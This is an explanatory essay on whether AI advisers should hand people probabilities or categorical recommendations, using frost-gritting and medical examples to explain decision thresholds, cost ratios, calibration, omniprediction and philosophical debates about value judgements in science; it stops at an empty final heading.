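# Should AI advisers give people probabilities or make the decision themselves?

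## What an AI adviser can hand over

An AI adviser is a computer system that estimates something uncertain for a person or institution making a decision. It can report the estimate as a probability, or go further and issue a categorical call, such as warn, treat, detain or refuse. Forecasters, doctors, judges and lenders receive both kinds of advice, and people now bring similar questions to general-purpose language models.

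Suppose a town council and the owner of a small car park both trust a forecast that gives a 20% chance of overnight frost. The council has to decide whether to salt its roads, and the owner has to decide whether to salt the tarmac. The council would pay for lorries, crews and salt, but a main road that freezes before the morning traffic could kill someone. The owner would pay a contractor for one visit, but if the car park freezes, the owner can keep it closed until mid-morning and lose a few hours' takings. So the council may reasonably salt and the owner may reasonably do nothing, even though they agree on the chance of frost.

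Councils have to decide throughout the winter whether to grit their roads. West Sussex, in southern England, receives a 24-hour forecast around noon and decides for each part of the county whether to grit, not grit, or wait for another forecast at 5 pm (West Sussex County Council, *How we decide when to grit roads*). The Met Office, the UK's national weather service, offers site-specific forecasts to contractors who grit private premises (Howard, 2014, *How to predict when the car park gritters are really needed*). In an experiment in *Voicing Uncertainty* (2024), volunteers face the same gritting decision with a fictional budget.

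### Estimate, threshold, action

Advice about frost often runs together three steps that different people could carry out: estimating the probability, setting the decision threshold, and acting.

Estimating a probability is a matter of fact and skill. The European weather-forecasting centre, ECMWF, put an AI system into operation on 1 July 2025 that produces 51 slightly different forecasts at a time (ECMWF, 2025). If 10 of the 51 show freezing air temperatures, the raw share is about 20%. Someone still has to adjust that figure for the road surface, because roads retain heat and their temperature can differ from that of the air.

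The decision threshold is the probability at or above which one acts. It depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, so meteorology cannot supply it. The worse an icy road is compared with a wasted salting run, the lower the threshold should be. The last step is acting, when somebody compares the estimate with the threshold and either sends the lorries out or leaves them in the depot.

Published rules can leave the middle step incomplete. According to Lambeth Council's *When do we grit?*, the London borough grits only if the road surface temperature "could fall below 1°C". The temperature is exact, but "could" might mean a 5% chance or a 50% chance, and whoever reads the forecast that evening decides which. Surrey County Council's *Gritting, winter service and snow* has a similar gap, because when the forecast is less certain, the council monitors conditions and grits "if needed".

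Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, separates beliefs about what will happen from the value of the consequences. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) built test cases on that separation in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*. In one, a language model reads about a 27-year-old student who has passed none of nine courses, and estimates how likely the student is to drop out. The model is also told how bad it would be to miss a dropout, but not how bad it would be to give unnecessary support. The correct answer is a probability and no decision, because the model would need both values to work out how likely dropout must be to justify support.

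Research on automation divides the work differently. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed four classes of function that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing it. Setting the threshold is part of selecting a decision rather than a separate class, so it is easy to overlook.

### Errors, costs and scores

A *false alarm* is acting when the event doesn't happen, such as sending lorries to salt roads that stay at 3°C all night. A *miss* is failing to act when the event does happen, such as keeping the lorries in on a night when the roads freeze. Medical and statistical writers usually call these false positives and false negatives.

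The *cost ratio* is how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If the council considers one icy, untreated night as bad as ten wasted salting runs, its cost ratio is ten. Surgeons make the same kind of judgement. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps doctors choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Experts often recommend a 10% threshold for advanced surgery, which means accepting up to nine women who have it for a benign tumour for every one who has it for a malignant tumour. Discussions with clinicians from different countries produced possible thresholds from 5% to 40% for this same decision.

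Comparing a probability with a threshold makes sense only if the probability is *calibrated*, meaning that about one in five of all the nights with a 20% forecast should bring frost. Some early machine-learning weather models were prone to poor calibration. ECMWF's *Newsletter #185* explains that their training produced overly smooth forecasts, so the forecasts in a batch were too similar and the resulting probabilities could be wrong. Calibration alone is not enough, though. If one winter night in five freezes, a forecaster who announces 20% every evening is perfectly calibrated but gives the council no way to tell one night from another.

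A *risk score* is a number or rank that orders cases by estimated risk and may not be a calibrated probability. A road engineer might score each stretch of road from 1 to 10 for ice. A stretch with a 6 is more likely to freeze than one with a 3, but it need not be twice as likely, and the engineer cannot tell from the scores alone how often either freezes. People usually call the score at which they act a cut-off rather than a threshold. Van Calster and colleagues show how little a ranking guarantees. If every probability from the ovarian model were divided by 100, any measure that depends only on the order of the patients would stay the same, but a woman at extremely high risk of cancer would fall below the threshold for advanced surgery.

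### From a probability to an action

The frost advice can reach the council in at least five forms. The figures here are only illustrations.

| Form of advice | What the council receives | What the council still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | "Frost 20% likely" | Its own threshold, and whether to salt |
| Band or colour | "Amber", for any chance from 15% up to 40% | What to do on an amber night |
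| Alert above a cut-off | A message whenever the chance reaches 15% | Whether an alert is reason enough to salt |
| Recommendation | "Salt tonight" | Whether to follow it |
| Action by the system | Notice that the software has dispatched the lorries | Nothing that night; only whether to keep the system, and on what settings |

*Coarsening* means replacing a probability with a few bands or a yes-or-no signal. How much it harms the recipient's decision depends on the probability at which they would act. A council that acts at 15% loses nothing from the amber band, because it would salt on every amber night. A car park owner who would act at 30% can't tell from an amber signal whether to salt, because the band includes probabilities above and below 30%.

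An alert means that the chance of icy roads has reached a certain level. A recommendation to salt the roads also includes the judgement that salting is worth its cost at that level. The two may still carry the same single bit of information, and a council that salts on every alert treats them alike.

A person can *override* a recommendation by deciding to depart from it, as when a duty engineer keeps the lorries in although the software recommended salting. In an example from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), an air-traffic controller can accept a recommendation, override it, adjust it, or check it with pilots and supervisors. If the risk looks high, the controller can also turn off some AI functions for a time and go back to manual procedures.

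These forms overlap in practice. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) describes several displays of AI information for clinicians choosing a treatment. Some gave the patient's overall risk of a bad outcome, another compared the risk under different treatments, another summarised how often each action was taken, and one recommended a treatment. Only the last was an explicit recommendation, but a clinician could infer the recommended plan when one treatment had a significantly better risk score than the rest, and could also read the most common action as a recommendation.

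An AI system's output is a recommendation, rather than a decision, if a person evaluates it before it takes effect. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which explain the EU's AI Act, use hiring as an example. A system that proposes a candidate for people to evaluate makes a recommendation. If the employer applies the proposal automatically, it becomes a decision.

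A pilot programme in Utah is close to that line. The state lets an AI agent from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions such as hypertension and diabetes, with physicians reviewing its output for the first 250 patients, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The output amounts to a recommendation during that review, but it is an action if no physician checks the renewal before it takes effect. Over the first five months, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians, who worked for Doctronic, agreed with those recommendations 91% of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

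A system can also use *selective automation*, deciding the cases in which it is confident and advising people on the rest. Gritting software might send out the lorries when the chance of ice is 90%, keep them in when it is 2%, and leave the decision to the duty engineer when it is 20%.

### Who can own the threshold

Turning a probability into a call requires a threshold, even if nobody wrote it down. The *threshold owner* is the person or body with the authority to set and change it. The *principal* is the person or institution being advised, whose costs are at stake. A car park owner who reads the forecast and chooses when to salt is both. If the owner instead subscribes to a service that texts "salt" to every customer when the probability reaches 15%, the owner is still the principal, but the company that runs the service is the threshold owner.

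Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022) describes how AI diagnosis currently works. The software calculates a probability of disease and recommends follow-up if it exceeds a threshold, say 80%. Programmers often set that threshold, and the doctor sees neither it nor the probability. The article also describes an arrangement in which the doctor sees the probability and decides on follow-up with the patient's wishes in mind, which puts the doctor in charge of the threshold.

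An institution can set one threshold for a whole population. NICE, which issues guidance for the health service in England, tells doctors to offer a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, to people whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is 10% or more on a standard calculator. Patients keep some authority, because those at or above the threshold can decline the drug, and NICE tells doctors not to rule it out for those below it who have an informed preference for taking it.

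Legislators tend to set risk cut-offs indirectly. The Code of Virginia's *§ 17.1-803. Powers and duties* required the state's sentencing commission to develop an instrument to predict the "relative risk" that a felon would become a threat to public safety. The commission then had to determine whether the state could feasibly place 25% of certain offenders in alternatives such as probation or home incarceration. A target like that pushes the cut-off towards the top of the lowest-risk quarter, without anyone having to state how many people the state would confine needlessly to prevent one crime.

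The AI can also end up setting the threshold by default. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) asked language models for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. They worked out which cost ratio best explained each model's recommendations. Even when the prompt gave no priorities, the models behaved as though some ratio applied, and that ratio varied between models and with how much reasoning each one did.

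### Why people disagree about the form

One worry is that a definite recommendation may settle a question of values that the AI should not settle. Yamin and colleagues point out that in emergency triage, no single weighting of missed emergencies against unnecessary referrals is right for everyone. A parent worried about a child at midnight can sensibly want a different weighting from a city hospital whose emergency department is full, and a rural clinic or a public insurer may want another. If all of them receive the same "go to hospital" or "wait until Monday", the adviser has picked one trade-off for everybody. The recipients may not notice, because a recommendation looks much like a finding of fact. *Automation bias*, the habit of following automated advice without enough checking, makes this worse. For example, a duty engineer who follows the software's advice to keep the lorries in,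 even though ice is already forming in the depot yard, gives up the last chance to correct the mistake.

The opposite worry is that someone given only a probability may not be able to use it well. They may misread it, perhaps taking "20%" to mean frost over a fifth of the town, or rounding it down to "no frost". Others may understand the figure but follow a hunch instead. Giving AI advice less weight than its accuracy warrants is called *under-response*, and it can leave the roads as icy as if there had been no forecast. An engineer with ten minutes before the crews go home may prefer a plain instruction from someone who has already weighed the costs. The car park owner may never have worked out what a frozen morning costs, and so may have no threshold to compare with the 20%.

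## How costs turn a probability into a decision

A decision threshold follows from two costs. Write cFP for the cost of a false alarm (a false positive), cFN for the cost of a miss (a false negative), and p for the probability of the event. Acting risks only a false alarm, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × cFP. Holding back risks only a miss, so its expected cost is p × cFN. Holding back is cheaper when p is low and acting is cheaper when p is high. The two cost the same at

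p* = cFP / (cFP + cFN)

and anyone who wants the lowest expected cost should act at or above that probability.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a missed case is r times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + r), so a ratio of 1 gives 50%, a ratio of 9 gives 10% and a ratio of 19 gives 5%. In the full version of their student example, Yamin and colleagues set the cost of unnecessary support at 100 and the cost of missing a dropout at 1,000, which gives a threshold of 9.1%. The threshold rises above 50% when a false alarm is the worse mistake. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the formula to kidneys from deceased donors, which a system can keep in the normal allocation sequence or route outside it. If wrongly routing a kidney outside the sequence is half as bad as wrongly keeping it in, the system should keep it in only when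 the probability that it belongs there is at least two-thirds.

Economists who study weather forecasts usually start from the cost C of protecting yourself and the loss L if the event happens and you are unprotected. Their rule is to protect yourself when the probability p of the event exceeds C/L. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses the same set-up for deciding whether to send an answer for review, where C is the cost of sending it and L is the cost of releasing a faulty one.

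The two rules are the same. On a night without frost, salting wastes C, so cFP = C. On a night with frost, salting costs C and not salting costs L, so cFN = L − C. The two add up to L, so the threshold cFP / (cFP + cFN) equals C/L. This assumes that salting prevents the whole loss. If it prevented only 80%, the council would need a probability above C / (0.8 × L) to justify salting.

Suppose that in the frost example the council pays £1,000 to salt the roads and loses £10,000 if frost comes and it hasn't salted. Its threshold for salting is then a 10% chance of frost. At a 20% chance, leaving the roads unsalted has an expected cost of £2,000, so the council salts. The car park owner pays a contractor £500 to salt and loses £1,500 on an unsalted frosty morning, so the owner's threshold is 33%. At a 20% chance of frost, the owner's expected loss is £300, which is less than the contractor's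 fee, so the owner doesn't salt.

### What a fixed warning costs

Suppose both of them get only a yes-or-no warning, which the forecaster issues when the chance of frost is 50% or more. On the night with a 20% chance of frost, no warning comes. A council that salts only when warned leaves the roads unsalted, and its expected cost is £2,000 when it could have been £1,000.

The loss over a whole winter depends on how often such nights occur. In a winter of 100 nights, a calibrated forecast might give a 2% chance of frost on 50 nights, 20% on 30 and 80% on 20. The expected number of frosts is then 1 + 6 + 16 = 23. The table shows each user's expected costs over the winter, including the cost of salting.

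| | Sees the probability | Warning at 50% | Warning at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council | £60,000 | £90,000 | £60,000 |
| Car park owner | £20,500 | £20,500 | £26,500 |

With the probabilities, the council salts on 50 nights and expects one frost on the other 50. With the warning set at 50%, it salts on 20 nights and expects seven frosts on the other 80, which costs it an extra £30,000. It can't recover that money by also salting on nights without a warning. Frost comes on 7 of those 80 nights, or 8.75%, which is just under the council's threshold, and salting every night would cost £100,000. The nights without a warning include 30 on which the council should salt and 50 on which it shouldn't, and it can't tell them apart.

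In this example, no single cut-off suits both the council and the car park owner. The owner loses nothing from the 50% warning, but if the forecaster lowers the cut-off to 10% to help the council, it costs the owner an extra £6,000 over the winter. Warnings then come on 50 nights, and 44% of those nights freeze, so the owner's best policy is still to salt on every warning.

The mathematician David Blackwell proved the general result in 1951. One signal is a *garbling* of another if you could produce it from the other without learning anything more about the world, as the forecaster produces the warning from the probability. A rational user never does worse with the original signal than with the garbled one, whatever the user's costs, because the user can always ignore the extra information. A council that knows the chance is 20%, for example, can behave as though it had heard only "no warning".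 Blackwell also proved the harder converse, that if one signal is at least as good as another for every possible decision, the second must be a garbling of the first.

The theorem assumes a *rational* council, meaning one that knows its costs, reads the probability correctly and does the arithmetic, all with negligible effort or expense. It does not guarantee that a probability is better than a warning for people who misread or ignore probabilities.

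### When there is time to find out more

Doctors can often order a test before deciding on treatment. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer showed that this option replaces the single threshold with two. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and follow the result.

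De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, explain where the two thresholds lie. At the testing threshold, a positive result would raise the probability of disease just to the level at which treatment is worthwhile. At the test-treatment threshold, a negative result would lower it just to that level. Outside the two, no result could change the decision, so there is no point in testing. If Se is the test's sensitivity (the share of sick people it detects) and Sp its specificity (the share of healthy people it clears), and the test itself is free and harmless, then

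testing threshold = (1 − Sp) × cFP / [(1 − Sp) × cFP + Se × cFN]

test-treatment threshold = Sp × cFP / [Sp × cFP + (1 − Se) × cFN]

A more accurate test moves the two apart, and a costly or risky one brings them together.

Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013), in *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, calculated thresholds for testing and treating patients with fever in rural Burkina Faso. For patients aged five and over, they estimated that untreated malaria killed 0.14% and treatment at most 0.01%, so without a test the treatment threshold was 7.1%. When a rapid test was available in the rainy season, the threshold for testing was 3% and the threshold for treating without testing was 60.9%. These patients had a 25.1% chance of malaria, so a nurse should test them. In the dry season the chance was 1.7%, just below the testing threshold of 1.8%, so the nurse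 should neither test nor treat. Children under five in the rainy season had a 63% chance of malaria, and their threshold for treating without testing was 3.2%, so the nurse should treat them at once.

Those figures count only deaths. Bisoffi and colleagues then added the price of the drug and the test, and valued each death averted at €3,150. The treatment threshold for the older group rose from 7.1% to 52.5%, and the test was no longer worth its price in the rainy season. With these costs included, a patient with the same 25.1% chance of malaria should get neither the test nor the standard drug combination.

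West Sussex has a similar middle band for its roads. In that band, the county waits for the 5 pm forecast, which serves the same purpose as a test.

### Counting what a rule is worth

A threshold settles one case. To judge a model over many cases, medical statisticians use *decision curve analysis*, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006. Its measure is *net benefit*:

net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t)

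Here n is the number of people, TP the number of true positives (sick people whom the model flags), FP the number of false positives and t the threshold. The last term is the weight of a false positive relative to a true positive. At a threshold of 10% it is one-ninth, the same trade-off as in the ovarian surgery example.

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) uses a hypothetical study of men who might need a prostate biopsy. In every 1,000 men, 100 have high-grade cancer. A new test with a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90% finds 40 of them and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900. At a threshold of 10%, the test's net benefit is 0.04 − 0.09/9 = 0.03, as good as finding three cancers per 100 men with no needless biopsies. Giving every man a biopsy has a net benefit of 0.10 − 0.90/9 = 0, the same as giving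 nobody one.

A man who is more afraid of cancer and would accept a biopsy at a 5% risk counts the harm of a false positive as one-nineteenth of the benefit of a true positive. The test then scores 0.035 and a biopsy for everyone scores 0.053, so he should skip the test and have the biopsy. Pauker and Kassirer's formulas give the same answer, since at that ratio the test-treatment threshold is 7.3%, which is below his 10% risk.

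A decision curve repeats this calculation across the range of thresholds reasonable people might hold, and compares the model with acting on everybody and acting on nobody. At the council's threshold of 10%, the same formula gives a net benefit of 0.189 for seeing the probabilities and 0.156 for the 50% warning. The difference is 3.3 frosts per 100 nights, which at £9,000 per miss comes to the £30,000 in the table.

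### What the probability has to be like

These calculations depend on the stated probability being accurate. If people are to apply their own thresholds, the forecaster's probabilities must be roughly accurate near each of those thresholds, which is harder than issuing one warning.

*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives two checks for a model at any one threshold. Using the model beats acting on nobody if the event rate among the cases it flags is above the threshold, and it beats acting on everybody if the event rate among the unflagged cases is below the threshold. A forecaster who issues a single warning has to pass these checks at only one threshold, while one who publishes probabilities for unknown users has to pass them at every threshold a user might have. Even passing at every threshold is a low standard, because a miscalibrated model can beat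 both defaults and still do much worse than it would after correction (Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*).

A forecast can also be calibrated on average but wrong in particular places. Suppose half the roads in a county with a 20% forecast are bridges and exposed lanes that freeze 32% of the time, and the other half are sheltered town streets that freeze 8% of the time. The forecast is perfectly calibrated across the county, but a town council with only sheltered streets sees 20% when the true chance is 8%. Its threshold for salting is 10%, so it spends £1,000 to avoid an expected loss of £800, wasting an average of £200 on each such night.

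The error does no harm to the car park owner in the same town, who wouldn't salt at either 8% or 20%, or to a hospital that salts its entrance at 5% and so would salt at both. It harms only those whose thresholds lie between 8% and 20%, and the harm is greatest just below 20%. Someone who would pay £1,900 to prevent a £10,000 loss, for example, spends £1,100 more than the £800 they would expect to lose at 8%. The opposite error would cost the council more, because with a forecast of 8% and a true chance of 20%, it would leave the roads unsalted and add £1,000 to its expected costs.

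A council that keeps records can partly correct for this. After enough winters, it will notice that its streets freeze on about 8% of the nights given a 20% chance, and can treat a 20% forecast as about 8%. The car park owner looks at a forecast only a few times a year and has no such records, so they depend on the forecaster to have checked sheltered streets separately.

The probabilities also need to vary from night to night. If the forecaster gave 23% on all 100 nights, the council would salt every time and pay £100,000 instead of £60,000. Statisticians measure this variation as *resolution*, which for a calibrated forecast is the variance of its probabilities. Resolution is one component of the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't).

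Two systems can have the same resolution and be useful to different people. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) constructs an example with two perfectly calibrated systems that look for cancerous blood cells. System A gives a probability of 0% for a sixth of the images, 50% for two-thirds and 100% for the last sixth. System B gives about 21% for half of the images and 79% for the other half. Both have a resolution of 1/12.

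A clinician who acts when the probability of cancer reaches 25% does better with System A. System A rules out cancer with certainty in a sixth of the images, while System B's low value of 21% is so close to 25% that not acting on those images gains little. If acting on a cancerous cell gains 1 − t and acting on a healthy one loses t, where t is the threshold, the average gain over never acting is 0.292 with A and 0.269 with B. At a threshold of 50%, System B does better, with a gain of 0.144 against 0.083 for A, because two-thirds of System A's answers are exactly 50%, where acting and not acting are equally good on average. Neither system is a garbling of the other, so Blackwell's theorem doesn't rank them, and a buyer needs to know the threshold to choose between them.

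The usual scores have built-in thresholds. According to *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), plain accuracy treats a false alarm and a miss as equally bad. The Brier score and log loss in effect average over many cost ratios, with weights that are implausible for decisions such as treating a disease. Expected calibration error, probably the best-known measure of calibration, doesn't correspond to any such average.

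### One forecast for many users

*Decision calibration* is a way to test a forecast against the decisions people make with it. The user has a cost function, which gives the cost of each action under each outcome. The forecast implies an average cost for the best action. If the user's actual average cost matches it, the forecast is decision-calibrated for that user. The difference between the two costs is the *cost gap*.

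In *Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker's Perspective*, Raeth and Ludwig (2025) ran the first test of this kind on leading weather models, comparing ECMWF's physics-based model with ArchesWeatherGen, a machine-learning model. Each produced 50 forecasts at a time for Europe in 2021, up to 15 days ahead. Simulated users then decided whether to protect crops from frost, whether to take measures against extreme heat, and how much wind power to promise to the grid.

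The two models did about equally well on the standard scores for temperature, but they differed on the crop task. ArchesWeatherGen had smaller cost gaps for plants that die only at low temperatures, but its lead shrank or reversed for more delicate plants. Changing the relative cost of the two mistakes had a similar effect. In the heat task, ArchesWeatherGen's advantage grew with the temperature at which harm peaked, and it did better around the Mediterranean than in central Europe. The wind task showed only small differences. A farmer and a health authority could therefore have good reason to prefer different models, which the standard scores would not reveal.

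These results cover one year and two models. Raeth and Ludwig checked each model against a different weather record, which may explain some of the smaller differences. They also had to invent the cost functions because they couldn't find one written down for any weather decision.

The cost gap can also mislead, because it doesn't show whether the decision was right. The town council that salts at a stated 20% when the true probability is 8% expects to pay £1,000 and does pay £1,000, so its gap is zero although it made the wrong decision. The car park owner makes the right decision but expects to lose £300 and loses £120 on average, a gap of £180. Raeth and Ludwig found the same effect with wind turbines, where switching off has a fixed cost and so always produces a gap of zero. For that reason they report users' actual costs alongside the gap, and a good forecast should keep both low.

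Testing a model for each user is possible only if the users are known. *Omniprediction*, a branch of machine-learning theory, covers users whose costs are unknown during training. The developer trains a single predictor. Later, each user supplies a cost function, treats the predictor's output as the true probability, and picks the action with the lowest expected cost. This second step, which *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) describes as post-processing, needs no new data or training. A car park owner, for example, would compare the output with 33%.

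The theory compares the result with a set of rival rules, such as "salt if the afternoon temperature is below 4°C" and every other rule of that form. A predictor is an omnipredictor if, for every cost function in some broad family,

average cost of acting on the predictor ≤ average cost of the best rival rule + ε

where ε is a small allowance for error. The best rival rule may be different for each cost function. So the council gives up almost nothing by using the shared predictor instead of commissioning the best rule of that form for its own costs. This weakens one practical argument for categorical calls, that a developer must build the costs into the model during training to get good decisions out of it.

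The guarantee is limited to the rules the predictor is compared with. A predictor that beats every rule based on afternoon temperature may still do worse than an engineer who also knows the humidity and the state of the roads. The guarantee also holds only on average over all the cases, so it might not hold for the town with the sheltered streets. *Panprediction* (2025) extends the idea to cover many groups as well as many cost functions.

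Pool Adjacent Violators, a 1955 algorithm discussed in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025), can do some of this. It corrects a set of probabilities against past outcomes. If nights with a 30% forecast froze less often than nights with a 20% forecast, the algorithm merges the two groups and gives both the combined frequency of freezing. The corrected probabilities are an omnipredictor when the rivals are all the other corrections that never give a lower forecast a higher probability than a higher forecast.

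### Where the simple rule runs out

The formula p* = cFP / (cFP + cFN) covers a choice between two actions. Real choices often have more, and Raeth and Ludwig's wind farm had eleven. The user can still work out the expected cost of each action and choose the lowest, but a single threshold is no longer enough. Suppose the council could also salt only its main roads, for £400, and prevent £6,000 of the £10,000 loss. It should then do nothing below 6.7%, salt the main roads between 6.7% and 15%, and salt everything above 15%. At 12%, a warning based on the old threshold would lead the council to salt every road, although salting only the main roads has a lower expected cost.

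Limited capacity also changes the rule, because the formula applies to each case separately. Suppose the council has one lorry free and two roads left, so it can salt only one. Salting either road costs £1,000. The first has a 20% chance of frost and £10,000 at stake, so salting it saves £1,000 on average after costs. The second has a 12% chance and £30,000 at stake, so salting it saves £2,600. Both are above their thresholds, but the lorry should go to the second road, even though it is less likely to freeze. The council needs to know the stakes to work this out, whether it receives warnings or probabilities. De Rooij and colleagues describe a similar problem in clinics that are short of tests, where patients who barely exceed the testing threshold may have to wait.

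Often nobody can say how bad each kind of error would be. De Rooij and colleagues reviewed five studies of how probable tuberculosis should be before clinicians treat it. Calculations from the harms of the disease and the drugs mostly put the threshold at 2–3%, but most physicians said they wouldn't treat below 20–50%. In Rwanda, 28 health professionals gave an average threshold of 52.5%, though their own estimates of the harms implied 2.8%, or 11.9% once the calculation included costs and regret. One explanation is that doctors feel worse about a death from a drug they prescribed needlessly than about a death from a disease they left untreated. The formula can't show whether that is a legitimate value or a bias. If it is a legitimate value, the calculation gave too little weight to the harm of needless treatment. If it is a bias, patients with a 10% chance of tuberculosis are going without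 treatment for no good reason.

A rough idea of the costs is often enough, though. A council that knows only that its threshold is between 5% and 15% should still salt when the forecast is 20%. It has to think harder only on nights when the forecast falls inside that range, and it needs to see the probability to identify those nights.

The last difficulty is that the user may know something the adviser doesn't. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that AI systems in fields such as healthcare often lack context that the experts have. In such cases, the right probability to compare with the threshold is the user's own, which combines the AI's figure with whatever else the user knows.

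Suppose the car park owner reads the 20% forecast, then sees that the cloud has cleared earlier than the forecaster expected. Suppose also that, for any given forecast, an early clearing is three times as common before a frost as before a mild night. A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by three gives 3 to 4, or 43%, which is above the owner's 33% threshold, so the owner should call the contractor. If the owner had only the 50% warning service and received no warning, they would start from 8.75%, the frost rate across all nights without a warning. The early clearing would raise that to only 22%, so the owner would leave the car park unsalted.

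## Whether reporting only probabilities keeps value judgements out of the advice

A forecaster who reports a 20% chance of frost leaves the council and the car park owner to weigh their own costs, and so seems to report only facts. Philosophers of science have disagreed since the 1950s about whether experts can avoid value judgements in this way, though they usually discuss scientists rather than forecasters.

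### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

*The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) starts from the premise that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends "on how serious a mistake would be". We would want to be very sure before accepting that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, and less sure before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how probable the Manhattan Project's physicists had needed it to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether any of them had put the question in that form.

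In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) agreed that accepting a hypothesis would take a value judgement, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus. A physician inoculating a child needs to be much surer that the vaccine is safe than a vet inoculating a pet monkey. If the scientist gives a single verdict on the batch, it may be wrong for one of them. Applying the strictest standard to everyone doesn't solve this, because the vet may then have to throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys.

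Jeffrey thought the scientist could either give the physician and the vet the same probability and let each decide, or make a separate decision for each of them. He preferred giving the probability, particularly for scientific laws, because people use them in too many decisions for anyone to judge each one. But his argument counts only against giving everybody the same verdict. An adviser who knows that this batch is for a child could still give a definite verdict for that case.

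### Whether "20%" is itself a verdict

Rudner anticipated the proposal to report only probabilities. He argued that a scientist who determines that the probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that it is p, and that accepting a hypothesis requires value judgements. Jeffrey answered that it is not a scientist's job to accept hypotheses, including those about probabilities. His answer is consistent, but it doesn't explain what scientists are doing when they publish a probability. Jeffrey counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his view, and admitted that these difficulties might be fatal.

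A better answer for him is that a forecaster can average conflicting probabilities without knowing how much harm an icy road would do. Suppose one model puts the chance of frost at 8% and another at 32%, and the forecaster has no reason to trust either more. Having to accept one figure and discard the other would mean judging which mistake was worse, but the forecaster can average them and report 20%. The average can also reflect any doubts about weighting the models equally. Because expected costs change in proportion to the probability, the average is all the council or the car park owner needs from the forecaster to decide that night. Someone who could wait for a later forecast would also want to know that the models disagree.

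In practice, the forecaster has to decide when to stop checking. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, defend Rudner on this point. A forecaster can consider more or fewer possible sources of error, and can state a probability more or less precisely, and each choice has advantages and drawbacks. Whether another hour of checking is worthwhile depends on what is at stake. They add that people's degrees of belief are often indeterminate, so the forecaster may have no exact weights to average.

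So Rudner's rejoinder fails logically, but it describes working forecasters fairly well. How much this matters depends on the size of the remaining error. If another hour of work would have moved the forecast from 20% to 22%, only users whose threshold for acting lies between those figures would have acted differently.

### Judgements inside the research

The philosopher Carl Hempel introduced the term *inductive risk* in 1965 for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) argued that scientists run this risk throughout their research, including when they choose methods and classify data. If so, they make some value judgements before they arrive at any probability.

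Her main example is a study of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, which toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They dosed rats for two years and looked for liver tumours in the females. Pathologists re-read the slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and again in 1990 at the paper industry's request. The three readings produced different tumour counts. In 1990 the seven pathologists could not agree on how to classify the slides, so they took a majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after that reading.

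A pathologist who calls every borderline slide benign will rarely raise a false alarm but will probably miss some cancers, which makes dioxin look safer than it is. One who calls them all malignant makes it look more dangerous, and industry may then pay for needless regulation. Hiding the dose from the pathologists normally reduces the problem by spreading errors evenly across dosed and undosed animals, but it couldn't fully work here because the higher doses had left visible liver damage and most of the borderline slides came from those groups.

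A developer who trains a model on such slides passes the judgement on to its users. Suppose that of every 100 slides, 10 are plainly malignant and another 6 are borderline. A model trained on the labels of the pathologist who calls borderline slides benign will give an average probability of malignancy of 10%, and a model trained on the other pathologist's labels will give 16%. Both can be perfectly calibrated against their own labels, so a calibration check won't reveal the difference. Even a clinician who chooses a threshold carefully can't allow for it unless someone explains how the pathologist labelled the borderline slides. Jeffrey's division of labour assumes that the user can see every judgement that matters, and Douglas's case shows that this assumption can be false.

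Researchers disagree about how much such choices distort a probability. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, describes an exchange about climate models. Eric Winsberg argued that when modellers choose between two ways of solving a problem, they also choose between different balances of risk, so value judgements affect the uncertainty estimates. Wendy Parker replied that he had exaggerated the influence of social values on those estimates. The dioxin slides are an unusually clear case, because the pathologists could foresee which way a lenient or strict reading would push the regulators.

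### Hedging instead of choosing

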